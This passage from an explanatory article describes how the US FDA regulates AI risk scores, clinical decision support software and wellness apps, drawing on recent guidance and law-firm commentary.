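The draft may already affect reviews. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from another law firm, Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA's questions about the security of AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concern products that never connect to the internet. The firm advises device companies, so it sees these questions first-hand but also has an interest in drawing attention to them.

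Many survey-trained scores would never reach such a review. Under US law, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include a single laboratory result.
- It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
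- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

A tool that gives one risk figure instead of a list of options may not meet the third criterion. Under FDA's 2022 guidance, risk scores for a specific disease failed it. The 2026 version drops that statement, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains, and gives examples of risk scores for which the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. FDA contrasts these with similar tools that it would still oversee. It could also decide later to enforce the rules for the tools in its examples.

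| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would still oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain | The same tool, if it predicts an event within 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

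The five-variable model of Lin and colleagues resembles the first example because it uses routine facts and blood markers to estimate risk years ahead. The FDA might treat it the same way if a doctor used it, though it predicts death from any cause.

FDA still recommends that developers of software that meets the four criteria explain how to obtain each input and describe the training data, so that doctors can judge whether it represents their patients. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one example, a tool that uses step counts shows the doctor how many days of data are missing. These measures would help with a skipped question or an impossible blood pressure. They wouldn't detect a smoker who denies smoking, because that answer is complete and ordinary. FDA's recommendations for such software don't include testing it with false answers.

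Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, but a biological-age app may avoid device rules as a low-risk wellness product. *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists two routes. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to disease, is not a device. If the software links that lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, FDA doesn't enforce the device rules. An app that used biological age to diagnose heart disease would qualify for neither route.

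A wellness product with a wearable sensor may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range. But it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. A user with a loose sensor could therefore get a warning and not know whether he is ill or needs to tighten the strap and measure again.
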